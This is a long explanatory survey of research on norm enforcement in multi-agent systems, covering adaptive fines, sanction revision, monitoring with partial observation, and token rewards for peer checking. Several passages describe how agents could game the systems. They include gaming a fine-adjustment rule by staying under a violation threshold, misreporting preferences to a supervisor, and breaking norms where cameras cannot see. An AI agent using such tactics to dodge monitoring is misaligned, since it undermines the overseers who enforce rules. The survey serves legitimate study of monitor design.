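The station program keeps fining passengers 10 euros until a programmer changes the amount, even if that is too little to deter them. Lopes Cardoso's doctoral thesis at the University of Porto, *Electronic Institutions with Normative Environments for Agent-based E-contracting* (2010), describes an institution for trading agents that adjusts its own fines. He and his supervisor, Eugénio Oliveira, had presented the idea in *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework* (2009).

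### Contracts that the agents write themselves

AMELI's designer fixes the rules before any agent arrives, but in the Porto institution the agents negotiate contracts with one another, and the institution turns each contract into norms and monitors them. It offers default norms for common types of contract, which the parties can keep or replace. Under the default contract of sale, the seller must deliver and the buyer must then pay. In one of the thesis's examples, a laptop buyer wants a trial period, so the parties replace the default payment norm with one that obliges the buyer to pay only if it has not returned the laptop in time.

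The goods and the money move outside the institution's software, so the institution depends on reports. It accepts a report of payment from an agent in the role of a bank, but not from the debtor. Lopes Cardoso assumes that agents who comply will make sure the institution receives a report of it.

### A missed deadline is not yet a violation

Each obligation in a contract has the form

Obl_b,c (l ≺ f ≺ d)

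Agent *b* owes it to agent *c* to bring about *f* after time *l* (the liveline) and before the deadline *d*. The thesis includes a liveline because a buyer may have nowhere to store goods that arrive early.

If *d* passes without *f*, the institution records that *b* has missed the deadline, but the obligation continues. If *b* delivers before *c* denounces it to the institution, the obligation counts as fulfilled. If *c* denounces *b* first, the obligation counts as violated and *b* can no longer fulfil it. Lopes Cardoso bases this on the United Nations convention on international sales, which lets a seller remedy a failure after the delivery date if the delay is not unreasonable, and lets each party give the other more time.

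In another example, an agent called LIACC buys ten desks at 20 each from ForOffice. If the desks are late, the contract stays in force unless LIACC denounces ForOffice, which ends it. Since cancelling brings LIACC no compensation, it should denounce only when late desks are worth less to it than the 200 it would pay for them.

As soon as LIACC misses the payment deadline, it also owes 10% interest, here 20, whether or not ForOffice complains. If LIACC doesn't pay the interest either, the monitoring software has no further penalty to impose. It only reports LIACC's record to a separate reputation service that helps other agents choose partners.

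### A fine on every obligation

The parties to a contract cannot foresee every way one of them might profit from breaking it. Lopes Cardoso therefore proposes that the institution add its own fine to every obligation, on top of whatever the contract provides. The fine starts at zero. Agents cannot avoid paying it, since the institution can, for example, take a deposit when they enter.

He also assumes that the institution detects every violation at no cost. This makes *p* equal to 1 in the deterrence condition, so the institution only has to choose the size of the fine. It cannot calculate the right size because it does not know how much the agents care about fines or about their partners, so it finds a size by trial and error.

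After each step of the simulation, the institution compares the number of violations of each obligation with a tolerated number:

T = 2θN / (1 + e^(−5x/N)) − θN

*N* is the number of agents in the system, *x* is the number that had to decide in this step whether to fulfil the obligation, and *θ* is a threshold, set at 0.1. If there were more than *T* violations, the fine rises by 0.1; otherwise it falls by 0.01. The institution rounds the fine to one decimal place when charging an agent.

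With 10,000 agents, *T* is about 987 if all of them face the obligation in the same step, 462 if 2,000 do, and 25 if 100 do. So the rule allows violations by about 10% of the agents facing the obligation when all 10,000 face it, but by almost 25% when only 100 do.

The fine also falls even when violations are few only because few agents are signing contracts. Lopes Cardoso intends this, since the fine may be keeping agents away. However, the fine can rise from 0 to 10 in 100 steps but needs 1,000 steps to fall back to 0.

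### Ten thousand simulated traders

Each simulated agent has two fixed traits between 0 and 1, risk tolerance (*R*) and social awareness (*S*). An agent without a contract gets the offer of a randomly chosen role in one. It signs if

highest fine in that role ≤ 10 × R / (1 − R)

Once it has signed, it fulfils an obligation if

gain from violating ≤ 10 × S / (1 − S)

An agent with both traits at 0.5 therefore accepts fines of up to 10 and turns down gains of up to 10. Fulfilling an obligation costs the agent 10 and gives its partner 12.

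The thesis defines eight strategies for estimating the gain. The simplest compares the cost of fulfilling with the fine. Others also include what the partner will owe in return. The most demanding is a minimax strategy, which evaluates every branch of the contract and assumes the partner does the same.

Lopes Cardoso ran the simulation with 10,000 agents for 1,000 steps. All fines started at zero, and both traits were spread evenly over the population. He reports results for five combinations of contract and strategy. The software acts as each agent's trading partner and always fulfils its obligations, so the agents do not trade with one another.

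In all five combinations, the fines that agents' behaviour made necessary rose until violations fell to the tolerated level, and then fluctuated slightly. The formulas show roughly where a fine should settle. Take an obligation that nothing else in the contract depends on, so that breaking it saves the agent 10 minus the fine:

| Fine | Signatories that would violate | Agents that would refuse the role |
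|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 17% | 44% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% |

The fine has to reach between 6.7 and 8.9 to bring violations down to the tolerated 10% to 25%. At that level, 40% or more of the agents would turn the role down, though they might accept the other role in the contract if its fine is lower.

Fines on different obligations can also affect one another. In one contract, each party owes the other something and has a fallback duty if it defaults. Minimax agents begin by breaking the first obligation because they expect their partner to default as well. This expectation changes as the rule raises the fines on the fallback duties. Before step 400, the agents have stopped breaking the two main obligations, and the fines on those return to zero. Nobody programmed this result, since the rule adjusts each fine separately. However, the partner would have complied all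 along, so the fines only corrected the agents' mistaken pessimism.

### When no fine is right

In most of these runs, the fines had only a marginal effect on the number of contracts. But minimax agents complied only when fines were higher, and the higher fines led the more cautious among them to sign fewer contracts.

Lopes Cardoso then tried populations in which most agents were alike. As he lowered the typical risk tolerance from 0.4 to 0.1, the highest fines fell and the rule raised other fines in the same contract to compensate. When he set both traits to around 0.1, the rule failed. The fines were high enough to keep most agents from signing, but too low to stop those who did sign from breaking their commitments.

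This follows from the formulas. An agent with both traits at 0.1 signs only if its highest fine is at most 1.1. At an obligation with no later consequences, it complies only if the fine is at least 8.9. No fine satisfies both conditions, so an institution with such members needs another way to make them comply. Reputation might work, but the simulation doesn't include it.

High fines can also hurt agents that mean to comply. The thesis acknowledges that agreeing to a fine is risky, because a trader may break the obligation by accident. According to economic work it cites, if every violator pays, the sanction should equal the harm done, or be lower if the traders dislike risk. A trader that earns 2 on each contract and accidentally fails in one out of ten would lose its whole profit to a fine of 20. Higher fines also require larger deposits, which some traders cannot afford.

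Every violation in the simulation is deliberate, so the experiments do not test this side of the trade-off. Accidents could drive the fine far too high. Suppose a port strike makes 30% of deliveries fail. That exceeds the tolerated number however many agents there are, so the fine rises by 0.1 in every step of the strike, although a higher fine cannot prevent these failures. After 100 such steps it has risen by 10, and it then takes 1,000 steps with few violations to return to its old level. The contracts described earlier have a partial remedy, because a buyer who knows about the strike can decline to denounce the seller. The simulation omits deadlines and denunciations, so the fine rule has no such safeguard.

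### A supervisor that learns what a norm achieves

The Porto rule is meant to keep violations at a tolerable number. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, instead adjust fines according to whether the norm is achieving its purpose. In their simulation of a two-lane ring road with a speed limit, the city council wants cars to complete a lap without long delays and wants few cars at a standstill. The program supervising the road changes the speeding fine when these objectives are not being met.

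The supervisor learns from three kinds of data: whether cars obey the limit, whether the road meets the two objectives, and the context (whether traffic is light or heavy and whether an obstacle blocks the outer lane). It stores what it learns in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables. With these it can calculate how likely the road is to meet its objectives in each context when cars obey the limit and when they break it.

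If the probability of success in some context is below a target, the supervisor looks for a new sanction in one of two ways. The first, called synergy, considers only whether success is more likely when cars obey or when they disobey. The supervisor picks the nearest untried sanction that should reduce violations if obeying helps, or increase them if disobeying helps.

The second, called sensitivity, also estimates how large the change must be. Let *A* be the probability of success when cars obey, *B* the probability when they violate, and *q* the share of violations. Overall success is then A(1 − q) + Bq, and the required change in *q* is

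(target − current success) / (B − A)

As an invented example, let *A* be 0.9, *B* 0.5 and *q* 0.5, which gives a current success of 0.7. To reach a target of 0.8, *q* has to change by 0.1/(−0.4) = −0.25, so violations must fall from 50% to 25%.

The supervisor then uses information about the drivers to identify which sanction would do that. The simulation has four types of driver. Cautious drivers prefer to go slowly, while the other three types want to go fast and will pay at most 0, 1 or 2 to do so. If the types are equally common, a sanction of 1 leaves up to 50% of drivers with a reason to speed, a sanction of 2 leaves 25%, and a sanction of 3 leaves none. In the example, the supervisor raises the sanction from 1 to 2.

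Dell'Anna and colleagues tested speed limits of 3 and 8 metres per second on three populations, one evenly mixed, one 75% cautious and one with 75% of the drivers willing to pay most. There were 40 or 100 cars on the road. With four possible sanctions in each of four contexts, the supervisor had 256 configurations to choose from. The researchers counted how many steps a search needed to find one that met the target:

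| Search method | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 4.98 |
| Synergy | 14.73 |
| Best method that ignores the data | 31.48 |
| Worst method that ignores the data | 209.44 |

The reported averages are 9.85 steps for the two informed methods and 92.39 for the three uninformed ones, but one very poor method accounts for most of that gap. In a fairer comparison, with the best uninformed method, sensitivity still needed only about a sixth as many steps. Synergy was less reliable. With mostly cautious drivers and the lower limit, it took 50 steps, while the best uninformed method took about 29.

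The test was also easier than enforcement on a real road would be. The researchers set the target for each scenario after looking at how all 256 configurations performed, so at least one of them always met it. The supervisor detected every violation and knew how many drivers of each type there were.

A designer can also revise the norm itself instead of the sanction. The same researchers' *Reasoning about Norms Revision* distinguishes between relaxing a norm so that it forbids less, strengthening it, and altering it in some other way. In their example of a 10-kilometre road that cars should leave within 35 minutes, the designer could raise the speed limit from 15 to 20 kilometres per hour. Drivers could then finish in 30 minutes without breaking the rule, which seems better than cutting the fine and hoping that they break it. A later paper, *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent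 Systems*, investigates how to rewrite prohibitions automatically using data from the running system.

### Could agents exploit the adjustment?

The simulated traders in Porto take the current fine as given, without considering how their own violations will affect the next one. The owner of a real trading agent could read the rule for changing fines and work out that effect.

One weakness is that the fine rises by 0.1 whether violations exceed the tolerated number by one or by thousands. Suppose all 10,000 agents break an obligation in the same step, while the fine is zero. Each saves 10 and pays nothing. The fine then rises to 0.1, but it returns to zero after ten steps without another increase, and the agents can repeat the process. In each of those ten steps, 986 agents can break the obligation without triggering an increase. Over the whole cycle, the agents would break about 18% of their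 obligations, and the fine would never exceed 0.1.

Ten thousand independent owners could hardly organise this, because each would gain by violating in the quiet steps as well. But if only 100 agents face a clause at a time, a single owner with 24 agents could break it in every step without ever raising the fine. With one more agent, the owner could also do harm by driving the fine up. Twenty-five violations in each of 40 steps would raise it from zero to 4, and agents with a risk tolerance below 0.29 would then refuse the role. The owner would make money doing this, since each violation saves more than it costs.

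The institution could make this harder by raising the fine in proportion to the excess and by counting violations per owner, if it can tell who owns each agent. Under a fixed schedule of escalating fines, such as researchers later tried on language-model firms, agents have no adjustment to manipulate, but the institution can't correct a fine that is too low for everybody.

The ring-road supervisor has a different weakness, its information about drivers. A driver willing to pay 2 could pretend its limit was 1, so the supervisor would expect a sanction of 2 to stop it. But the driver would keep speeding, and the supervisor would see the violations and could raise the sanction to 3. The deception probably gains the driver only a little time.

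### Fewer violations, but of what use?

Violations can fall for reasons unrelated to the norm's purpose. In a traffic jam, every driver obeys the speed limit because nobody can speed, but the council achieves none of its objectives. In the Porto contracts, an obligation counts as violated only once the other party denounces it, so the number of violations would fall if a powerful buyer persuaded its suppliers to keep quiet.

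Higher fines may also lead agents to trade less. Suppose agents sign 1,000 contracts and break 200. After the fine rises, they sign 500 and break 25. The violation rate falls from 20% to 5%, but completed contracts also fall, from 800 to 475. This is a bad result for an institution that exists to help agents trade, and the institution can detect it only by counting completed contracts.

The ring road provides evidence that full compliance can prevent a system from meeting its target. With mostly cautious drivers and a limit of 3 metres per second, only ten of the 256 configurations met the target. In all ten, 9% to 17% of behaviour in light traffic with an obstacle violated the limit, and some violations occurred whenever the road was clear. Under the limit of 8 metres per second, however, the best configurations required every car to comply in light traffic with an obstacle. A rule that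 always steers towards 10% violations might do well by luck under the lower limit, but would do badly under the higher one.

Measuring the objective directly, as Dell'Anna and colleagues do, avoids this mistake but can lead to another. Their network learns which behaviour is correlated with success, but that behaviour may not cause the success. If fog makes drivers slow down and also causes jams, the data will link obeying the speed limit with jams, and the supervisor may cut the fine for speeding in fog. Traffic density and obstacles cannot cause this error, because the network takes both into account. To prevent the error with fog, the designer would have to anticipate fog and give the supervisor a way to detect it.

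## A monitor that sees only some of the agents' actions

The simulated institutions that adjusted their own fines detected every violation, which real monitors can rarely do. Speed cameras, for example, are expensive, so traffic authorities install a few in critical places, and drivers can speed unseen everywhere else. Each violation the monitor misses lowers *p* in the deterrence condition, so the same fine deters less.

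In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Natalia Criado and Jose Such try to infer some of the violations a monitor misses, because hidden actions often have visible effects. For example, the authorities cannot watch a black-market sale, but they may detect the money laundering that follows it.

### What the monitor knows

Criado and Such describe the world as a set of facts, such as which office each robot in a building is in. An action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can perform it, and postconditions, which it makes true. Their robots have one action:

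move(R, X, Y)

The preconditions for moving robot *R* from office *X* to *Y* are that *R* is in *X* and that a corridor leads from *X* to *Y*. The postconditions are that *R* is in *Y* and no longer in *X*. An action can also require or rule out another action at the same moment.

A norm consists of a type (obligation or prohibition), a condition and an action. In the example, if a robot occupies an office, no other robot may move into it. Every agent performs one action in each step, and the monitor observes only some of these actions. In the example, it observes moves along corridors that have a camera.

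The monitor deduces facts from the actions it observes. If a camera records a robot moving from *a* to *b*, the monitor can deduce that the robot was in *a* before the move and is in *b* after it. When some actions in a step are hidden, the monitor can still rely on an older fact only if none of the hidden actions could have changed it.

### One hidden move

In an invented example, a building has five offices and two robots, r1 in office *a* and r2 in office *c*. Cameras cover the corridors *a–b* and *a–e*, but not *a–c* or *c–d*. The robots may also wait where they are.

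In step 1, r1 moves from *a* to *b* on camera, while r2 moves from *c* to *a* unseen. Office *a* was occupied when the step began, so r2 has violated the norm. In step 2, a camera records r2 going from *a* to *e*. The monitor then reasons as follows:

1. A robot can leave only the office it is in, so r2 was in *a* at the end of step 1.
2. At the start of step 1, r2 was in *c*. It could have moved to *a*, moved to *d* or waited.
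3. Moving to *d* or waiting would not have put r2 in *a*, so it must have moved to *a*.
4. At the start of step 1, r1 was in *a*, so the norm prohibited this move. The monitor records a violation by r2.

The monitor detects the violation one step late, and whether it does so depends on what r2 does next. If r2 had gone back to *c* through the unwatched corridor, all three possibilities would have remained, two of them permitted, so the monitor would have recorded nothing. The published algorithm re-examines only the previous step, so it would not check this one again later.

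Obligations are harder to monitor because the monitor has to know what every agent did in a step to establish that nobody performed the obligatory action.

### The full search and the approximation

When several agents are hidden, the monitor can search in two ways. The full search builds every combination of hidden actions, with one action per hidden agent, and discards those that conflict with the known facts. It accepts an action as certain only if every remaining combination contains it.

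In the approximation, the monitor checks each agent separately. If an agent has only one possible action left, the monitor infers that the agent performed it and adds the action's preconditions and postconditions to the known facts. It then checks the other agents again, because the new facts may rule out some of their actions.

The approximation considers each agent separately, so it can miss connections between their actions. Suppose a heavy cabinet moves only if two robots push it together. The monitor has established that r1 pushed and that r2 either pushed or waited. The full search rejects the combination in which r2 waited, because r1 could not have moved the cabinet alone. The approximation does not check this condition, so it keeps both possibilities for r2.

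Unlike the full search, the approximation has a rule for finding a violation when every action an agent could have taken breaks the norm. In the paper's example, which has three robots, a robot in office *d* can move only to *a* or *e*, and both are occupied, so either move breaks the norm. Criado and Such call this a *discovered* violation, as opposed to an *identified* one, where the monitor knows which action the agent took. The monitor can tell which robot broke the norm but may name the wrong move. If the possible violations differ in seriousness, a system that presumes innocence should assume the least serious. The robot had no permitted move, because the example doesn't let robots wait. The method doesn't determine whether such an agent is to blame, though Criado and Such note that these cases can reveal a badly designed norm.

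The two searches differ greatly in cost. Let |Ag| be the number of agents, |D| the number of kinds of action, and *I* the largest number of ways to fill in the details of one kind. The paper gives these worst cases:

full search: |Ag|^(|D| × I)

approximation: |Ag|² × |D| × I

Counting the combinations directly puts the number of agents in the exponent instead, but that count also grows far too fast. If ten hidden robots each have three possible moves, there are 30 moves to check separately but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. The paper reports no running times in seconds, but it describes the full search as intractable for most buildings of the larger size in its experiments. The approximation handled simulations with up to 500 agents.

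### How many violations the monitor finds

Criado and Such tested the method on randomly generated buildings in which every robot chose its moves at random. They ran each simulation 100 times, for 100 steps each time. The large buildings had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The small ones, which the full search could handle, had up to ten offices and five robots. For comparison, a traditional monitor counted only the violations it could establish from observed actions. The table gives the percentage of violations found, with discovered violations after the plus sign.

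| Corridors with cameras | Large: traditional | Large: approximation | Small: traditional | Small: full search | Small: approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 + 9 | 16 | 32 | 32 + 6 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 + 12 | 32 | 68 | 67 + 5 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 + 10 | 56 | 88 | 88 + 3 |
| 80% | 78 | 91 + 4 | 76 | 99 | 99 + 0 |

With cameras in 20% of the corridors of a large building, inference raises the detection rate from 11% to 23%. The fine needed to deter a violation that gains an agent 100 therefore falls from about 909 to about 435. In the small buildings, the approximation matches the full search or does slightly better, because it also reports discovered violations.

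Inference works best when agents have few options. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, the approximation found 98% of violations and the traditional monitor found 51%. When a corridor linked every pair of offices, they found 56% and 42%.

A second set of experiments used randomly generated actions and norms, including obligations and actions that depend on one another. With up to five agents and a 20% chance of observing each action, the full search found 50% of violations, the approximation 37% and the traditional monitor 23%. In these simulations the monitor always knew which agents had done nothing. That assumption suits a computer network, where the operator can see who sent data without knowing what it contained, but it may not hold in other systems.

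All these agents acted at random, so none tried to avoid the cameras. An owner who knew where the cameras were could have a robot break the norm only where it would leave no evidence, and *p* for that robot might be close to zero.

### Missed violations and false accusations

Criado and Such design their method never to accuse an agent that complied, though it may miss violations. As long as their assumptions hold, the monitor's list of possible actions always includes what the agent really did. If only one action remains on the list, the agent must have done it, and if every action on the list is forbidden, the agent must have done something forbidden.

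The method assumes that every action has a fixed result, that only the agents' actions change the world, and that the monitor's observations and its list of possible actions are correct. If a technician carries r2 from *c* to *a* to charge it, and r2 later leaves *a* on camera, the monitor wrongly concludes that r2 drove into an occupied office and accuses it. A camera that confuses two robots or a corridor missing from the plan could also lead to a false accusation. If the monitor didn't know where the robots started, it would only miss some violations, but a wrong belief about where they started could make it accuse a robot falsely.

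The experiments do not show how often this would happen, because the simulated buildings satisfied all the assumptions and the paper reports no rate of false accusations. An operator could at least record the evidence behind each accusation, so that r2's owner can point out information the monitor lacked.

### What a given monitor can detect at all

A monitor may fail to find a violation because it reasoned badly or because its observations didn't show whether one occurred. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, provide a way to distinguish these cases. They call a complete history of the system a run and treat a norm as the set of runs it allows. A monitor *m* maps each run *r* to the set *m(r)* of runs that, as far as it can tell, may have happened.

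- If every run in *m(r)* breaks the norm, the monitor detects a violation.
- If every run in *m(r)* complies, it detects compliance.
- If the set contains both kinds, it cannot decide.

A monitor is *sound* for a norm if every violation it detects really occurred, and *complete* if it detects every violation that occurs. Any monitor that always keeps the true run in *m(r)* is sound, since the true run must break the norm if all the runs in the set do. (The paper calls a false accusation a "false negative", the reverse of common usage.)

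Completeness is harder to achieve. Bulling and colleagues study monitors that each answer one yes-or-no question about a run, and show how to combine them. A run remains possible for the combined monitor only if it is possible for each of its parts:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(r) = m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r)

One abstract example amounts to a rule that exactly one of two gates must be open. A sensor on only one gate never detects a violation, because either reading is compatible with both a lawful and an unlawful position of the other gate. Sensors on both gates together distinguish all four combinations of open and closed, so they detect every violation. A single device that reports only whether both gates are open would miss the violation in which both are closed.

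*n* such monitors can sort the runs into at most 2ⁿ groups, and the combination is complete exactly when no group contains both compliant and violating runs. Checking this for a given system is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

This result also limits inference. If a compliant run and a violating run produce the same observations, no search can tell them apart. If the operator fines the agent in both cases, the probability *p* of fining a violator equals the probability *q* of fining a compliant agent. The left-hand side of the condition (p − q) × F ≥ G is then zero, so no fine, however large, gives the agent a reason to comply.

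### Norms whose violation leaves no trace

More sensors can help if the operator's budget allows them. In *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, Criado (2018) looks for the best selection within a budget. *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, also addresses this problem. In Criado's example, the users of a smart home must not turn the thermostat up or down, and must not open the window while the air conditioner is on. Monitoring the air conditioner's controls costs 5 and monitoring the window costs 1, so a budget of 5 does not cover both. The window sensor is almost worthless alone because it does not show whether the air conditioner is on. The sensor on the controls detects every forbidden change to the thermostat but cannot detect an open window.

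The owner could block violations of the window rule with a lock that engages whenever the air conditioner is on, but Criado objects that this would frustrate users. Blocking can also require information. In the robots' building, a door that opens only when the next office is empty has to detect whether anyone is there. A wall across an unwatched corridor needs no sensor, but it also stops every permitted move through the corridor.

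Sometimes an action is visible but the facts that determine whether it breaks a norm are not. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies language-model agents whose actions look legitimate but break company policy because of facts the agent can't see. For example, an agent might send a document to a client whose contract has just ended. The paper's program, Sentinel, keeps a model of the organisation's records, simulates each action on it, and allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. This works only if the model contains the relevant facts.

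Another option is to restate the norm in terms the monitor can observe. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, do this automatically, choosing the version that leaves the fewest violations of the original norm undetected. In their example, a road has a limit of 60 miles per hour and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80, but the camera can detect only speeds above 70, so it cannot tell 60 from 70. A limit of 70 would be fully enforceable, but drivers could then do 70 without penalty. Similarly, a university that cannot automatically check whether students receive proper feedback could check that each message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text, but a careless lecturer could meet that requirement with empty phrases.

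If neither blocking violations nor restating the norm is acceptable, the operator has to leave enforcement to the agents. They may see what the cameras miss, since a robot already in an office notices another one coming in, but they need a reason to report it.

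## Agents paid in tokens to check one another

In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Natasha Alechina, Joseph Halpern, Ian Kash and Brian Logan give agents a reason to look for violations. Under their scheme, an agent pays a token to act in the system and can earn tokens by finding violations.

One example is a website where agents post content, such as prices or invitations to tender. Posts must not contain copyrighted images or abusive comments, and the operator may face a lawsuit if they do. Checking every post could cost the operator too much. The operator could pay checkers out of fines, but an agent can escape a fine by leaving and coming back under another name. Under the token scheme, agents check one another's posts to earn the tokens they need to post, so the scheme needs neither fines nor the operator's money.

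Checkers examine posts before they appear, and the site discards any post that a checker proves to be bad. The violations they catch never take effect, as under regimentation, but an unchecked post goes up whatever it contains.

### One round, token by token

The scheme adapts an earlier one for file sharing, described by Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006) in *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*. They wanted to discourage people from downloading files without offering any. On one network, Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared nothing. In their system, whoever requests a file pays a token to whoever supplies it.

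Paying checkers is harder than paying suppliers, because any agent can claim to have checked a post. The website therefore rewards only checkers that find a violation. If a share *b* of posts contain violations, the reward is 1/b tokens, so a checker earns an average of one token per check, which is also the price of a post.

Suppose 20% of posts are bad, so the reward is five tokens, and agents volunteer to check whenever they have fewer than five. Suppose also that in one round uma has three tokens, vic four, wes two and xan seven.

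1. The system picks uma at random to post. Uma pays one token to another agent picked at random, vic.
2. Uma asks for volunteers. Vic now has five tokens and stays out, as does xan. The system picks wes at random from the agents that volunteer.
3. If the post is good, it appears, and wes earns nothing for the work.
4. If the post is bad, wes supplies the proof and the site discards it. The system then picks an agent at random from those with at least five tokens, here xan, to pay wes the reward.

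| Agent | At the start | After uma pays | After wes finds a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| uma | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| vic | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| wes | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| xan | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Uma's token goes to vic, who did nothing to earn it and can spend it on a later post. Xan pays for uma's violation because, if uma had to pay, nobody could post without holding six tokens, one for the fee and five for a possible reward. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, add that as long as violations are accidental, each agent pays the same on average under either rule.

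When agents pay one another, the total number of tokens they hold never changes. If the operator collected the fees and paid the rewards itself, that total would vary with luck. Over 1,000 posts the operator would collect 1,000 tokens, but if 180 posts turned out bad instead of the expected 200, it would pay back only 900.

The total number of tokens matters because agents can have too many as well as too few. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) retells the story of a babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill whose members paid one another in coupons. When coupons were scarce, couples stayed at home to save them, so nobody could earn any. The co-op issued more, and eventually most couples felt rich and no longer wanted to babysit. Checking on the website would also stop if every agent had five tokens or more.

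### When violations are accidents

In the simpler of the paper's two settings, agents don't know when their posts are bad and gain nothing extra from bad ones. A post is worth 1 to its author if it appears, and checking lowers the checker's utility by α, a number between 0 and 1. Agents discount future benefits by a factor δ.

Tokens can only be used to pay for posts. An agent with few tokens volunteers to check so that it can afford its next post. An agent with many would do the work of checking now for a post far in the future, so it prefers to wait. It therefore makes sense for an agent to volunteer only when its token count is below some threshold *k*.

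In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a looser form of the Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The paper's first theorem is that for every ε above zero, if the agents are patient enough (δ is close enough to 1) and numerous enough, there is a threshold *k* such that "volunteer when you have fewer than *k* tokens" is an ε-Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium agents check every post, so enforcement is perfect.

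The theorem assumes that the agents are alike, always have something to post, and can all check one another. It also assumes that bad posts occur at a constant, known rate and that a check always finds the violation.

The proof first works out how much competition a volunteer faces. In the long run, every allocation of the tokens among the agents is equally likely, but some patterns (how many agents hold no tokens, one token, and so on) arise in far more ways than others. With two tokens and 1,000 agents, one agent can hold both tokens in 1,000 ways, but two agents can hold one each in 499,500 ways. A large system therefore stays close to a single pattern, and an agent can predict how many others will volunteer. If the others raise their threshold, tokens become harder to earn, so the agent's own best threshold rises too. For patient agents, there is a threshold *k* that is an agent's best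 choice when all the others also use *k*.

Unfortunately, there is also an equilibrium in which no agent ever checks. The researchers suggest that the operator publish the checking strategy, ask agents to follow it, and, if necessary, threaten to shut down the site.

Checking every post is worthwhile only if violations do enough harm. If each costs the operator *C*, total welfare rises when

C > (b + α) / b

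When α is 0.1 and 20% of posts are bad, a violation must cost more than 1.5 times the value of a post. If only 1% are bad, it must cost more than 11 times that value.

### How many agents are enough?

The theorem doesn't state how many agents are required, so the researchers simulated the system with an average of two tokens per agent, a threshold of five and 20% bad posts. They measured the distance between the actual and predicted distributions of tokens. With 1,000 agents or more, the distance stayed below 0.005 for a million rounds. Three or four agents in 1,000 holding one amount instead of another would produce a distance of roughly 0.005. With 100 agents, it stayed below 0.05, which the researchers think may be tolerable. Even when every agent started with either no tokens or nine, the system came close to the predicted distribution within about five rounds per agent.

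The researchers also tried taking one token from each of five agents instead of five from one. This changed the pattern more than they expected and left more agents with no tokens, but the new pattern was just as stable.

These results support the theory's predictions about tokens, but they do not show whether agents would choose to check, because the researchers programmed every agent to use the threshold of five. In the predicted pattern, with two tokens per agent, about 30% of agents have none at any given moment and miss their turn if the system picks them to post. Four tokens per agent would cut this to about 15%, but would bring the system closer to the point where nobody volunteers.

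### Why perfect enforcement defeats itself

In the other setting, agents choose whether to break the norm, and a bad post is worth κ to its author, where κ is greater than 1. The second theorem states that no equilibrium then gives perfect enforcement. Suppose there were one:

1. Checkers would catch every bad post. A good post is worth 1 and a discarded one nothing, so no agent would submit a bad one.
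2. With no bad posts to find, checking would cost α and never earn a reward. A checker would do better to approve posts without looking.
3. With nobody looking, an agent could gain by submitting a bad post.

So some agent could always do better by changing its behaviour, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

Designers of blockchains, shared ledgers whose users verify one another's entries, call this problem the verifier's dilemma. *It Takes Two* (2024) presents a similar theorem, that if verification costs anything, no equilibrium without randomisation keeps both sides honest. *opML* (2024), which is about checking machine-learning results, points out that a rational checker stops checking once the rate of cheating falls below a certain level, even if some cheating remains.

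One remedy is to plant violations for checkers to find. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) finds in simulations that the problem gets worse with fewer invalid transactions, and suggests that operators make sure some are invalid. But *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) warns that checkers might learn which participants plant errors and check only them. Somebody must also bear the penalties for the planted errors.

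### A tolerated rate of violations

In the token scheme, the operator leaves some posts unchecked and lets the agents commit a small, steady number of violations. The operator does not plant any errors.

The operator chooses a tolerable share of bad posts, β*, and sets the reward at 1/β*. After an agent submits a post, the operator has it checked with probability 1 − 1/κ. If κ is 2, agents check half the posts. A bad post then has an even chance of getting through, so it is worth 1 on average, the same as a good post. An agent that submits a bad post risks losing κ to gain κ − 1, so *F* is κ, *G* is κ − 1, and the two sides of the deterrence condition are equal, with *p* × κ = κ − 1.

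Agents now have no reason to prefer good posts or bad ones, so the operator has to steer them towards β*. It tracks the share β of bad posts found so far and checks with probability 1 − β*/(βκ). With β* at 2% and κ at 2, the rule works like this:

| Bad posts so far | Chance of a check | Average value of a bad post |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 2 |
| 2% | 50% | 1 |
| 4% | 75% | 0.5 |
| 8% | 87.5% | 0.25 |

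If violations are too rare, bad posts become more profitable than good ones, so the operator in effect invites more violations, which the researchers themselves call perverse. To avoid reacting to chance, they suggest waiting about 1,000 rounds and then correcting only if the number of violations is more than two standard deviations from the expected number. If agents have checked 500 posts by then, the operator expects ten bad ones and would accept anything from four to sixteen.

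The third theorem states that, with enough patient agents, this is again an ε-Nash equilibrium for some threshold, and agents submit bad posts with probability β*. In the example, 2% of submissions are bad and checkers catch half of them, so 1% of submissions breach the norm and still appear on the site.

Lowering the violation rate β* requires a larger reward but no extra checking, because the share of posts checked depends only on κ. When β* is 2%, the reward is 50 tokens, and a checker has a 36% chance of finding nothing in 50 checks. When β* is 0.1%, the reward is 1,000 tokens. If 1,000 agents have two tokens each on average, at most two of them could hold enough to pay it. The designer can make violations as rare as desired only if the system is large enough and the agents are patient enough.

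The operator also has to know κ. If 5% of agents value a bad post at 3 and the rest at 2, the share of bad posts under the rule settles at 3% instead of 2%. And the argument for letting a random agent pay the reward no longer works, because an agent that violates the norm at every opportunity contributes no more than one that never does.

### Agents that work together

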